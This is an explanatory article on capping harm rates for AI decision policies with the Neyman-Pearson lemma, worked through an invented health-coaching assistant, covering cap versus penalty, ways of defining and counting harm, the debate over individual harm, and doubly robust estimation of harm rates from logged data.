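# Neyman-Pearson caps on harm rates for AI decision policies

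## Decision policies, harm caps and the Neyman-Pearson idea

A decision policy is a rule that maps what an automated system knows about a user to an action. A harm cap is a fixed limit on how often the policy may harm the people it serves. Under a cap, the designer looks for the policy that does the most good among those whose harm rate stays below the limit. Neyman and Pearson solved a problem of the same mathematical form in 1933 to design statistical tests that limit false alarms.

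Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI health-coaching assistant chooses between two actions for each user. It either switches on an intensive coaching mode, with daily targets and frequent reminders (action 1), or gives ordinary answers to the user's questions (action 0). Action 0 is the baseline, what the user would get without the intervention. The assistant knows some features X of the user (age, sleep, recorded activity and stated goals). The outcome Y, measured three months later, is 1 if the user is doing well by some agreed measure and 0 if not. Intensive coaching gets some people moving who would otherwise have stayed inactive. Others would have done well without it, but with it they overtrain or give up. The numbers below are also invented, but AI health coaches are on sale. Persaud (2026), in *Don't like Google Health's AI Coach?*, explains how to turn off one that Google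 offers as a premium feature.

Companies already run policies that sort users in this way. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the account's age and the hours when its owner is active. ChatGPT applies a restricted mode if the owner is probably under 18 or if the estimate is uncertain, and an adult restricted by mistake can restore full access with a selfie. Such a policy can restrict an adult or miss a minor, and the announcement gives no maximum rate for either mistake. ChatGPT also adjusts its caution within conversations, using short notes on earlier warning signs. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in internal tests of deliberately difficult cases, these notes improved safe responses by 39% in suicide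 and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes.

### Why a good average is not enough

Policies are usually designed to achieve the best average outcome. In *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Jin and Egami (2026) argue against relying on this aim with a simple example, in which an intervention helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. Because the average gain is positive (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2), a policy that maximises the average gives the intervention to everyone, including the 40% it harms.

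Two groups can have the same average gain and very different amounts of harm. Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, compare a drug that helps 80% of one group and harms the other 20% with a drug that helps 60% of another group and has no effect on the rest. The average gain is 0.6 in both cases. People disagree about whether that difference in harm should matter. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, discuss a much-debated example in which a treatment cuts deaths by 28 percentage points among both women and men. It harms no women, but among men it saves 49% and kills 21%. They find it very hard to say whether a doctor should withhold the treatment from a man on these grounds, but they think it uncontroversial that women should get priority if there isn't enough treatment for everyone.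 A harm cap requires only this weaker judgment about priority and a decision about how much total harm is tolerable.

AI assistance could plausibly have mixed effects of this kind. Jin and Egami cite a randomised experiment in a consulting firm, where access to AI could lower the productivity of highly skilled consultants on hard tasks, and a study in which generative AI without guardrails harmed high-school students' learning in mathematics.

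### Potential outcomes, propensity and two uses of data

To speak of harm to a person is to compare two outcomes for that person. Statisticians write Y(1) for the outcome the user would have with the intervention and Y(0) for the outcome under the baseline, and call them potential outcomes. With outcomes of 1 and 0 there are four kinds of user:

- helped: Y(0) = 0 and Y(1) = 1
- harmed: Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0
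- well either way: both are 1
- unwell either way: both are 0

Each user gets only one action, so nobody ever observes both potential outcomes for the same person. An experiment can reveal μ1(x), the chance of a good outcome with the intervention among users with features x, and μ0(x), the same chance without it. Their difference, τ(x) = μ1(x) − μ0(x), is the conditional average effect. It equals the share helped minus the share harmed, so it doesn't reveal either share on its own. In Jin and Egami's 60/40 group, an experiment would find good outcomes for 60% of people with the intervention and 40% without it. It would find the same if the intervention helped 20%, harmed nobody and made no difference to the rest. For now, suppose we know the share harmed in each group. Capping it without that knowledge requires further methods.

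Even estimating μ1 and μ0 requires care about how the data were collected. The propensity, e(x), is the probability that the data-collecting system gave the intervention to a user with features x. The designers of a randomised experiment set it, perhaps at one half for everyone, but analysts using the logs of an assistant already in use have to estimate it. If the coaching assistant had mostly switched on intensive mode for people who were already keen, a plain comparison of users with and without the mode would mix its effects with those of their keenness. The standard remedy assumes, as Jin and Egami and Wu and colleagues all do, that among users with the same recorded features, the choice of action was independent of their potential outcomes. The propensity must also lie strictly between 0 and 1, because no comparison is possible within a group that always got the same action.

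Analysts also split their data into training data, which they use to fit the models that predict benefit and harm, and calibration data, which they hold back from training and use to set or check the threshold at which the policy acts. They need separate calibration data because a model adapts to the quirks of the users in its training data, so its errors on them tend to understate its errors on new users. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) use the same split for classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into two classes. Their procedure trains a scoring function on one part of the data and sets the cut-off on a left-out sample.

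### The problem of 1933

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson doubted that probability theory alone could give valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis is true or false. They looked instead for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would seldom lead to errors in the long run. One such rule is to compute a number from the data and reject the hypothesis whenever the number exceeds a limit.

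Such a rule can reject a true hypothesis or accept a false one. Neyman and Pearson recalled the old question of whether it is worse for a court to convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one, and answered that it depends on the consequences. They wrote that mathematics could show how to control the two risks, but that how to strike the balance "must be left to the investigator". They proposed fixing the chance of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis at a chosen level, then using the rule with that level that is most likely to reject the hypothesis when the alternative is true.

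In detection, the hypothesis is that the data are only noise, and the alternative is that they contain a signal. The best test maximises detections subject to a cap on false alarms. Let p0(x) be the probability density of the data x under noise and p1(x) the density under signal. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best test raises the alarm wherever the ratio p1(x)/p0(x) exceeds a threshold set so that false alarms just reach the cap.

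### The same problem as a budget

Nothing in the argument depends on signals and noise. Scauda and colleagues restate the lemma in a general form:

maximise E[a(X)c(X)] subject to E[b(X)c(X)] ≤ B

Here c(x) is the probability, from 0 to 1, of acting on a case with features x. Acting brings a gain a(x) ≥ 0 and a harm b(x) ≥ 0, E is the average over the population, and B is the harm budget. The optimal policy ranks cases by the ratio a(x)/b(x) and acts from the top down until the budget runs out. It therefore acts on every case with a ratio above some threshold λ and on none below it. On cases exactly at λ, it acts with a probability between 0 and 1 chosen to use up the budget. It always acts on cases with a gain and no harm. If the budget covers every case with a positive gain, the constraint has no effect. Replacing a with p1, b with p0, and the average over users with a sum over possible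 data sets gives the Neyman-Pearson test of 1933.

The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose a rival rule stays within the budget but acts on some cases with a low ratio while it passes over others with a high one. Drop a few of the low-ratio cases, enough to free one unit of budget, and spend that unit on high-ratio cases. Total cost has not changed and total gain has risen, so the rival was not the best rule. The algebra takes two lines. Let c* be the ranking rule and c any rival within the budget. For every x,

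(c*(x) − c(x)) · (a(x) − λb(x)) ≥ 0,

because c* is 1, its largest possible value, wherever the second factor is positive, and 0 wherever that factor is negative. Averaging over the population gives

E[ac*] − E[ac] ≥ λ(E[bc*] − E[bc]) ≥ 0,

where the last step holds because c* spends all of B and c spends at most B. Neyman and Pearson argued in the same way about regions of possible data: they set aside the part that two regions share and compared the remainders, which carry equal chances of a false alarm. *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs* (2021) uses the argument for treatment rules under a spending limit.

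For a harm cap, a(x) is the average gain τ(x) wherever that is positive, b(x) is the share of users with features x whom the intervention harms, and B is the cap α. (Harm rates can have other denominators; this one counts harmed users among all users.) Groups with no average gain stay on the baseline. Suppose that 1,000 users of the coaching assistant fall into four groups, and that intensive mode would have these effects if everyone got it:

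| Group | Users | Helped | Harmed | Net gain | Net gain per harmed user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor sleepers | 200 | 30 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Beginners | 300 | 75 | 15 | 60 | 4 |
| Returning after a break | 300 | 150 | 60 | 90 | 1.5 |
| Past injury | 200 | 40 | 60 | −20 | none |

Maximising the average means using intensive mode for the top three groups, which produces a net gain of 175 good outcomes and harms 80 users. If harm is capped at 5%, or 50 users, the ranking rule first selects the poor sleepers and the beginners, which harms 20 users. The cap allows 30 more, enough to include half of the returning users, whom the policy picks at random. The net gain is then 130. Ranking the groups by net gain per user would instead start with the returning users and reach the cap after 250 of them, for a net gain of 75.

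Allocation by ranking under a budget has a substantial record in the field, though the budget there was staff time. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, and its health workers telephone some of those who stop listening. According to *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025), about 200,000 mothers are enrolled at any one time and the staff can make about 1,000 calls a week. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, the system that chose whom to call. It was introduced in April 2022 and reached more than 350,000 mothers before the project ended in summer 2025. Each week it scored every mother by the smallest reward for not calling her that would make a planner indifferent between calling and not calling, and the workers called those with the highest scores. In a seven-week trial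 with 23,003 mothers, this method cut the loss of engagement by 32% compared with making no calls. Calling mothers in rotation cut it by 5.2%, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. The evidence from comparing the two calling methods directly was weaker (p = 0.098). Every call used the same amount of the budget, whereas under a harm cap the amount differs from user to user and has to be estimated.

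### A cap or a price

Instead of a cap, the designer can fix a penalty λ for harm in advance, and the policy then acts wherever τ(x) − λb(x) is positive. In a known population, this is nearly the same rule. Wu and colleagues prove that every cap tight enough to constrain the policy corresponds to a penalty, and that a tighter cap corresponds to a higher penalty. At penalty λ, the share helped has to exceed (1 + λ) times the share harmed. The 5% cap in the coaching example corresponds to a penalty of 1.5, so the borderline group has 2.5 users helped for each user harmed. *The Shadow Price of Power* (2009), Cosma Shalizi's note on the lemma, puts this in economic terms, with the region of action extended until the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost, and the threshold as the price.

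A cap and a weight on harm differ in the number that somebody has to choose and defend. A regulator or a user can understand a cap of "no more than 5% of users", and an auditor can try to check it. A weight of 1.5 is harder to argue about, and Wu and colleagues suggest that anyone who starts from such weights should work out the harm rates they imply. A weight can also miss the target. With a weight just below 1.5, the coaching policy includes all the returning users and harms 80 people, and with a weight just above 1.5, it leaves them all out and harms 20, so no weight by itself produces the target of 50.

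The gap is wider for policies produced by neural-network training. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a small example in which every penalty coefficient leads to a solution that either breaks the constraint or overshoots it and does much worse on the objective, and none leads to the best permitted solution. Finding a coefficient can also take a lot of computation. In one experiment, the search for one that would make a network 50% sparse took seven full training runs. For AI products, the paper's strongest argument seems to be about accountability. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the requirement as surely as raising a cap does, but it can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising a cap is a visible change to the requirement.

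Still, Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may fit better where a quantity is a soft preference, and they note that a constraint satisfied on training data may fail on new data. A cap has another weakness, which follows from the lemma. As long as any positive gain remains, the best policy keeps using the harm budget, however small the gain is relative to the harm. If intensive mode harmed 60 returning users for a net gain of one good outcome, a cap with enough room left would still allow it, while a penalty for each harm would not.

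A cap on harm and a fixed exchange rate between harm and benefit also behave differently when the population changes. If more users with fragile health sign up, a cap that someone keeps up to date holds total harm steady by giving up some benefit, while a fixed exchange rate lets harm rise. Economists know this choice from pollution control. Limiting the quantity of pollution is safer when the damage from each further unit climbs steeply, and setting a price on it is better when damage per unit is roughly constant and the cost of avoiding it is uncertain. A designer can also combine a cap on total harm with a minimum ratio of benefit to harm, below which the policy never acts. With a minimum of two net good outcomes per harmed user, the coaching assistant would leave all the returning users on ordinary answers and harm 20 people in 1,000, well below its cap of 50.

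## Choosing which harm to count and the rate to cap

Before a designer can cap harm at 5%, someone has to decide which events count as harm and what the 5% is a share of. These choices can change the permitted number of harmed people severalfold.

### Three events that people call harm

A recorded adverse event, H, is something bad that happens after the action and leaves a trace in the data, such as an injury that a user of the coaching assistant reports. A team can count these events directly among users who got intensive mode, but the count includes injuries that would have happened anyway and misses harm that leaves no record. Suppose the assistant gives intensive mode to the poor sleepers, the beginners and the returning users, 800 people in all, and harms 80 of them. Suppose also that 90 of the 800 report an injury, and 50 of those would have hurt themselves with ordinary answers. Intensive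 mode caused only 40 of the recorded injuries, and it also harmed 40 people who gave up exercise without telling anyone. The recorded count of 90 is close to the true 80 only because the 50 injuries it wrongly includes happen to roughly offset the 40 harms it misses.

A team can instead count every user who gets the intervention even though the average effect in their group, τ(x), is at or below some margin. The margin is zero if any average gain justifies the intervention, and higher if the gain must also make up for the intervention's downsides. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, call it interventionist harm to treat someone whose group does worse on average with the treatment, because an experiment can reveal this harm. They argue that medical practice often works this way. A doctor who gives a treatment that trials have found as good as the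 standard one has taken due care, even if some patients would have done better on the standard treatment.

This measure uses each group's average gain, so it can differ from the number of people harmed. In the coaching example, the average gain is 12.5 percentage points for poor sleepers, 20 for beginners, 30 for returning users and −10 for users with a past injury. With a margin of zero, treating anyone with a past injury counts as harm, including the 40 people whom the mode would help. With a margin of 15 points, treating the poor sleepers also counts, though the mode harms only 5 of those 200. Treating the returning users doesn't count at either margin, though the mode harms one in five of them. The measure also depends on what information the system has. If the assistant didn't ask about injuries and grouped the injured users with the returning ones, their combined average gain would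 be 14 points, and treating everyone would count as harmless at a margin of zero.

Individual harm means that a particular user is worse off with the intervention than without it. This is probably the closest of these measures to the everyday meaning of "harm", but no data set can show it directly. Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that data determine the share of users harmed only in degenerate cases, where the outcome under at least one of the actions is certain for practically every kind of user the change affects. In all other cases, the data give only a lower and an upper limit on that share. The numbers of users helped and harmed in the coaching example are therefore assumptions.

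### Three denominators

Suppose that an assistant has 10,000 users and that an intervention would harm 1,000 of them if everyone got it. The policy gives it to 4,000 users, including 200 of those 1,000. The 200 harmed users can be a share of three different totals:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Type I error: share of those whom the intervention would harm who get it | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |
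| Harm rate among the treated | 200 / 4,000 | 5% |
| Harm rate among all users | 200 / 10,000 | 2% |

The type I error is the classical Neyman-Pearson rate, equivalent to a detector's false-alarm rate. It depends on how well a policy tells vulnerable users from the rest, regardless of how common they are, so it is useful for comparing a screening model across populations. But it is a poor measure of the amount of harm. A rate of 20% means 20 harmed people in a population with 100 vulnerable users and 1,000 in a population with 5,000. For individual harm, another problem is that nobody can list the people in the denominator.

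The harm rate among the treated is the average risk to someone who gets the intervention. A policy can lower this rate by selecting users more carefully, but also by adding users on whom the intervention has no effect. Adding 4,000 such users would reduce the rate to 2.5%, with the same 200 people harmed. Capping the rate also does not limit total harm, which can grow with the number treated.

Capping the harm rate among all users limits the number of people harmed, but a policy can meet the cap by treating few people, even if it chooses them badly. With 10,000 users and a 2% cap, it could treat only 200 and harm all of them. A company could also dilute the rate by counting people who were never going to get the intervention. Adding 10,000 such people would halve the rate to 1%, with the same 200 harmed.

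*Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2023) studies decisions in which causing a bad outcome counts as worse than failing to prevent one. Its supplement caps harm among all users, limits the share treated, and looks for the policy that leaves the fewest people without a treatment that would have helped them. That objective removes the incentive to treat almost nobody.

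The choice of denominator matters a great deal in the coaching example, where intensive mode would harm 140 of the 1,000 users if everyone got it. These are the best policies under a cap of 5%:

| 5% of whom? | Who gets intensive mode | Harmed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | Poor sleepers, beginners, half the returning users | 50 | 130 |
| Users who get the mode | Poor sleepers, beginners, 33 returning users | 27 | 95 |
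| Users whom the mode would harm | Poor sleepers, 40 beginners | 7 | 33 |

A cap on the harm rate among treated users lets a policy treat high-risk users if it also treats enough low-risk ones. For example, six poor sleepers with a risk of 2.5% each and one returning user with a risk of 20% have an average risk of 5%, so a 5% cap allows the policy to treat all seven.

### Baseline, time window, unit and severity

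The number of people a policy harms depends on the baseline the designer compares it with. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm of an AI system's decision as the expected utility lost relative to a default decision. Scauda and colleagues allow the baseline to be the policy already in use, even if it assigns actions partly at random. If beginners already have intensive mode, switching it off harms the 75 whom it helps when the baseline is the current policy, but harms nobody when the baseline is ordinary answers.

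If the baseline for counting harm moves, comparisons between policies can go in a circle. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) shows this with an invented example about tuberculosis. Without treatment, a sixth of patients die within a year and the rest keep a latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with an extensively drug-resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cure a sixth without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant infection. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on nothing. Sawant and Stensrud conclude that average utility is a better guide than counts of individual harm. If individual harm is capped anyway, the example is a reason to keep one fixed baseline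 rather than compare each new version of an assistant only with the version before it.

The time window also matters. After a week, intensive mode may have done little more than make people sore. After three months some have given up, and after a year some of those may have started again. A running count of reported injuries can't fall as the window gets longer, but the number of people who are worse off on a given date can rise or fall.

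The unit can be a message, a conversation or a person. Suppose that each of 1,000 users gets one coaching message a day for 90 days, and that one message in 1,000 does harm. In conversations of ten messages, the rate is about 1% per conversation. If the harmful messages fall on users at random, about 8.6% of users get at least one. If they all go to nine people, ten messages each, the rate per person is 0.9%. A cap of 0.1% per message allows both patterns. (Messages to one person are also not independent pieces of evidence, which complicates the statistics.)

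A cap also needs a cut-off for how severe a harm must be to count. Of the 80 people harmed in the three coaching groups, perhaps 75 are a little less active than they would have been and 5 need medical treatment. A 5% cap on any worsening would forbid that policy, but a 1% cap on injuries that need treatment would allow it, even though 1% looks stricter. For outcomes on a scale, Kallus gives a version of the harm rate that can count only losses larger than a chosen margin. The method of Scauda and colleagues can instead cap the average size of the loss, so that ten people who each lose one point count as much as one person who loses ten. Separate caps for mild and serious harm are also possible, but then a single ranking of users generally no longer gives the best policy.

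### The dispute over individual harm

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that decisions should account for individual harm. They begin with a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may have no effect on who dies, or it may save 10% and kill another 10%. If it also relieved pain, anyone would take it in the first case, but many would refuse it in the second unless their pain was severe.

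In their main example, a drug cuts deaths by 28 percentage points in both sexes. In a trial, 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it. A survey then follows people who choose for themselves whether to take the drug, and 70% of each sex take it. Among men, 70% of those who take it survive, as do 70% of those who don't. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who don't.

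The result for men follows from arithmetic. Men who took the drug and survived make up 49% of all men (70% of 70%). According to the trial, 49% is also the share who would survive if every man took it, so none of the men who avoided the drug would have survived with it. The drug would therefore have killed the 70% of avoiders who survived without it, or 21% of all men. In the trial, 21% of men survive without the drug, and the surviving avoiders make up that entire share. So every man who took the drug and survived would have died without it, which means the drug saved 49% of men. The same steps for women give 28% saved and nobody harmed. These results assume that the trial and the survey drew on the same population, and that people respond to the drug in the same way whether they choose it or a trial assigns it.

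Mueller and Pearl think a man should know about a 21% risk of dying from the drug. They also see a practical use for the figure, because if researchers found a marker for the men at risk and withheld the drug from them alone, 70% of men would survive instead of 49%.

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided". Suppose a doctor insists on more than three men saved for each man harmed. The drug saves 49% of men and harms 21%, so it fails this test, and men go untreated and only 21% survive. Treating by average effect produces the most recoveries that the available information allows, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to call any other rule ethical. They also doubt that the survey and the trial would match in practice. Even in a large arthritis trial with two nearly identical halves, the patients in one half differed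 in important ways from those in the other. The example gives exact figures only because every man who avoided the drug would have died with it, and every man who took it would have died without it. If men's wishes predict their outcomes that well, a doctor can choose the treatment by asking each man whether he wants the drug.

Sarvet and Stensrud add that patients almost never learn which kind of patient they were, so nobody can check by direct observation how well a policy avoids individual harm. Their later paper, *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), proves that analysts who can properly combine trial and survey data can detect that a treatment is harmful without using individual harm. Average effects, taken separately among people who would and wouldn't choose the treatment, reveal harm in exactly the same cases. In Mueller and Pearl's example, the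 drug raises deaths by 70 percentage points among men who would avoid it and cuts them by 70 points among men who would take it. This is a strong result about detection, but a cap also requires knowing how much harm there is.

Some critics have questioned whether giving individual harm extra weight is coherent. Gelman and Mikhaeil's *Russian roulette* (2024) considers a choice between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7, where the extra weight can favour the more dangerous gun. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, prove that such preferences are coherent, in that they satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if they range over both potential outcomes. They also apply the same numbers to cash bail, supposing that 6/7 of defendants avoid rearrest with it and 5/6 without it. If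 the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%, and a judge could reasonably prefer release. Whether the extra weight is right therefore depends on the decision.

A decision may need only an upper limit on the share of patients harmed, which weakens the objection that nobody can know the exact share. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, revisit another example from Dawid and Senn, with the same trial results but different survey data. In this example, the drug harms at most 12% of patients. The three-to-one test requires less than 14%, so the drug passes even though the exact share is unknown. A designer can check a harm cap in the same way.

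Scauda and colleagues cap total harm and give women priority because they regard some individual harm as unavoidable in any broad policy. If the drug is scarce, this priority causes no extra deaths, because the average gain is the same in both sexes. But if there is enough for everyone, Dawid and Senn's objection still applies. Among 1,000 women and 1,000 men, a 5% cap on harm would allow treatment for all the women but only about 476 men, and about 147 more people would die than if everyone got the drug. Scauda and colleagues also acknowledge that a cap on the total doesn't protect every subgroup, and here men would bear all the harm. The priority for women also depends on the disputed survey. In the trial data alone, both sexes have the same average gain and the same worst-case harm, 21%, so a ranking based on those data could not favor either sex.

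### Which rate suits which decision

The average effect with a margin is usually the best measure for deciding whether a group should get an intervention. An experiment can estimate it, and with a margin of zero it doesn't sacrifice good outcomes. The designer should fix the list of user features in advance, so nobody can lower the count by collecting less information.

The harm rate among all eligible users is the natural choice for limiting the harm a whole deployment does, as long as the operator defines "eligible" beforehand and reports how many people got the intervention. A user who asks about the risk needs the rate among treated people in the same group, because an overall rate of 5% is little help to a returning user whose own risk is 20%. The type I error rate suits screening models whose mistakes someone can verify, such as a model that identifies minors' accounts. For rare and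 serious harms, such as hospital admissions, the practical measure is recorded adverse events, preferably with a randomly chosen group left on the baseline to show how many would have happened anyway.

A cap on individual harm is easiest to defend when the operator imposes the intervention and one user's gain can't make up for another's loss. It is hardest to defend when the outcome is survival, because the cap then results in more deaths. In either case it may be better to let people choose. The men in Mueller and Pearl's survey chose for themselves, and 70% of them survived, compared with 49% if all of them had taken the drug.

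The cap should state every choice the designer makes. For the coaching assistant, it might read: three months after the offer of intensive mode, no more than 2% of eligible adults may score ten or more points lower on the agreed wellbeing scale than they would have scored with ordinary answers.

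## Estimating a policy's harm rate from past decisions

Before launching a new policy, a team can often use logs from an earlier version of the system to estimate how many adverse events the new policy would produce. The logs record each user's features X, the system's action A, and whether an adverse event followed (H = 1 if so, 0 if not). But the new policy would have treated some of these users differently, and the logs don't show what would have happened to them as a result.

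In one example, 1,000 users of the coaching assistant all have the same recorded features. The old system chose between intensive mode and ordinary answers at random, giving each to 500 users. Of the 500 who got intensive mode, 25 reported an injury. The new policy would give intensive mode to all 1,000 users, so if the sample matches the population exactly, the policy's true injury rate is 5%.

### Prediction, weighting and the doubly robust score

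The simplest method is direct prediction. Analysts train a model on the logs to predict the chance of an event from a user's features and action, then average its predictions for the actions that the new policy would choose. Write m(x) for the predicted chance under the policy's action and h(x) for the true chance. If the predictions average 4%, the estimate is 4% even when the true rate is different, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) also point out in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* that the model is trained without reference to the new policy, so it may be most accurate for users and actions that matter little for evaluating that policy.

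Inverse weighting doesn't require predicting events. It keeps only the users who got the action that the policy would choose, and divides each one's outcome by the probability p(x) of that action. This probability is the propensity e(x) where the policy intervenes and 1 − e(x) where it doesn't. With p = 0.5, each of the 25 injuries counts twice, which makes 50 injuries per 1,000 users, or 5%. The method depends on having the correct p. If analysts wrongly put it at 0.4, each injury counts 2.5 times and the estimate rises to 6.25%.

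The doubly robust score starts from the prediction and uses weighting only to correct it:

score = m(X) + (1{A = π(X)} / p(X)) × (H − m(X))

Here π(X) is the action that the new policy would choose, and 1{A = π(X)} is 1 if the logged action matches it and 0 if not. With a predicted rate of 0.04 and p = 0.5, the scores are:

| Logged user | Number | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive mode, injury | 25 | 0.04 + 0.96/0.5 = 1.96 | 49 |
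| Intensive mode, no injury | 475 | 0.04 − 0.04/0.5 = −0.04 | −19 |
| Ordinary answers | 500 | 0.04 | 20 |

The scores add up to 50, so their average is 0.05, which is the true rate even though the prediction was wrong. A score of 1.96 is not a probability. Only averages of scores are meaningful, so a single user's score can't show whether the mode harmed that user.

A short calculation shows why one correct model is enough. Let p̂(x) be the propensity that the analysts plug in and p(x) the true one. Among users with features x, a share p(x) got the policy's action, and a share h(x) of those had an event. The average score is therefore

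m(x) + (p(x)/p̂(x)) × (h(x) − m(x)) = h(x) + (m(x) − h(x)) × (1 − p(x)/p̂(x)).

The error is a product of two factors, one for the prediction and one for the propensity. If either is zero for every kind of user, the error disappears. Here are the estimates in the example, where the true rate is 5%:

| Prediction | Propensity used | Direct prediction | Inverse weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
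| 4% (wrong) | 0.5 (right) | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| 5% (right) | 0.4 (wrong) | 5% | 6.25% | 5% |
| 4% (wrong) | 0.4 (wrong) | 4% | 6.25% | 5.25% |

If both models are slightly wrong, the product of their errors is usually small, but not always. For example, with a prediction of 4% and a propensity of 0.2, the doubly robust estimate is 6.5%, which is further from the truth than the prediction alone.

Dudík and colleagues also show that the combined estimate can vary much less from sample to sample than inverse weighting, because it puts the large weights on prediction errors instead of whole outcomes. This advantage is slight for a rare harm. In the example, the variance per user is 0.0975 with inverse weighting and 0.0951 with doubly robust scores, since nearly all of it comes from the injuries. The better reason to use the combined estimate for harm rates is that it protects against a wrong model.

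So far the score counts every event under the policy, including those that would have happened anyway. To isolate the policy's effect, analysts compute a second score for each user with the baseline as the chosen action, and subtract it from the first. In the earlier example, the 1,000 users reported 90 injuries, 50 of which the mode didn't cause. If the mode also prevented no injuries, the two scores would average 9% and 5%, and the policy's effect would be 4 percentage points. In general, the difference between the averages is the share of users for whom the policy caused an event minus the share for whom it prevented one.

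### Cross-fitting and the standard error

If analysts compute the scores on the same users they used to train the prediction model, the correction can miss much of the model's error. As an extreme case, suppose the model has memorised the outcomes of the 500 users who got intensive mode and predicts 4% for everyone else. For the memorised users, H − m(X) is zero, so their scores equal their outcomes and add up to 25. The other 500 scores add up to 20, so the estimate is 4.5%. The correction has removed only half of the model's error because it depends on the memorised users, whose outcomes the model fits perfectly.

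Much milder overfitting can also bias the estimate. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) constructs a model whose predictions lean towards each person's own outcome by an amount that shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the sample size. The model is excellent by ordinary standards, yet the bias it causes grows relative to the standard error as the sample grows. *Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning* (2022), a review of these methods, calls the problem "double-dipping".

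Cross-fitting avoids it by scoring each user with models that have never seen that user. With 10,000 users and five folds, the procedure is:

1. Assign the users at random to five folds of 2,000, keeping all of one person's records in the same fold.
2. Set fold 1 aside. Train the event model on the 8,000 users in the other folds, along with a propensity model if the true propensities are unknown.
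3. Use these models to compute the score of every user in fold 1.
4. Do the same for folds 2 to 5, training new models each time.
5. Average all 10,000 scores. The standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of 10,000, which is 100.

Cross-fitting wastes little data because every user contributes to the final average. When Chernozhukov and colleagues split their simulated sample in two and swapped the halves, the bias vanished and the spread of the estimates stayed about the same. Cross-fitting also produces prediction errors on held-out users without extra computation, as *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) notes, and a team can use these errors to check its models.

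In the coaching example, the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.31. With 1,000 users, the usual 95% interval around an estimate of 5% runs from 3.1% to 6.9%. With 10,000 users, it runs from 4.4% to 5.6%. Narrowing the interval to a tenth of a percentage point on either side would take about 365,000 users.

The interval requires more accurate models than the average does. The product of the two models' errors has to shrink faster than one over the square root of the sample size for the interval to be reliable. Two moderately good models can meet this condition, because it is enough for each error to shrink a little faster than one over the fourth root of the sample size. If the event model is right but the propensity model is badly wrong, the estimate still approaches the true rate, but the interval may be misleading. A team that set and recorded the propensities itself avoids this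 problem.

### What the estimate assumes

Even with perfect models and correctly recorded events, the estimate is right only if three further conditions hold. The most important is that there is no hidden confounding. In the earlier example, users' keenness would be a hidden confounder if the log didn't record it.

Double robustness doesn't protect against bias from an unrecorded feature that affects both who gets a mode and who is harmed by it. Suppose that among users with the same recorded features, half are frail and have a 9% risk of injury in intensive mode, while the other half have a 1% risk. If everyone got the mode, 5% would be injured. But the assistant didn't record frailty, and frail users often declined the mode, so only 20% of them got it, compared with 80% of the others. The injury rate among those who got it is then 2.6%. An outcome model trained on the log will correctly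 predict that rate, and a propensity model will correctly estimate a 0.5 probability of getting the mode, but the doubly robust estimate will still be 2.6%, about half the true rate. A policy of giving everyone the mode would therefore appear to meet a 3% cap when it actually breaks it.

Hidden confounding can also make a system look worse than it is. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) describe a router that sends harder questions to a larger language model, which then seems to perform worse because its questions are harder. They consider it an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough to correct for this. The dependable remedy is to choose the action at random for some users and record its probability at the time of the decision.

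The estimate also requires overlap, the earlier condition that no group always got the same action. Where overlap fails, the event model can only extrapolate from other users. Very small propensities are nearly as bad. With a propensity of 0.01 and a prediction of 0.04, a user who gets the mode and is injured has a score of 96.04. In a log of 1,000 users, that one injury adds 9.6 percentage points to the estimated rate. Engineers often limit extreme weights, but *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models, notes that this introduces bias. With plain inverse weighting of harmful events, such a limit can only lower the estimate, which could make a policy that exceeds the harm cap appear to meet it.

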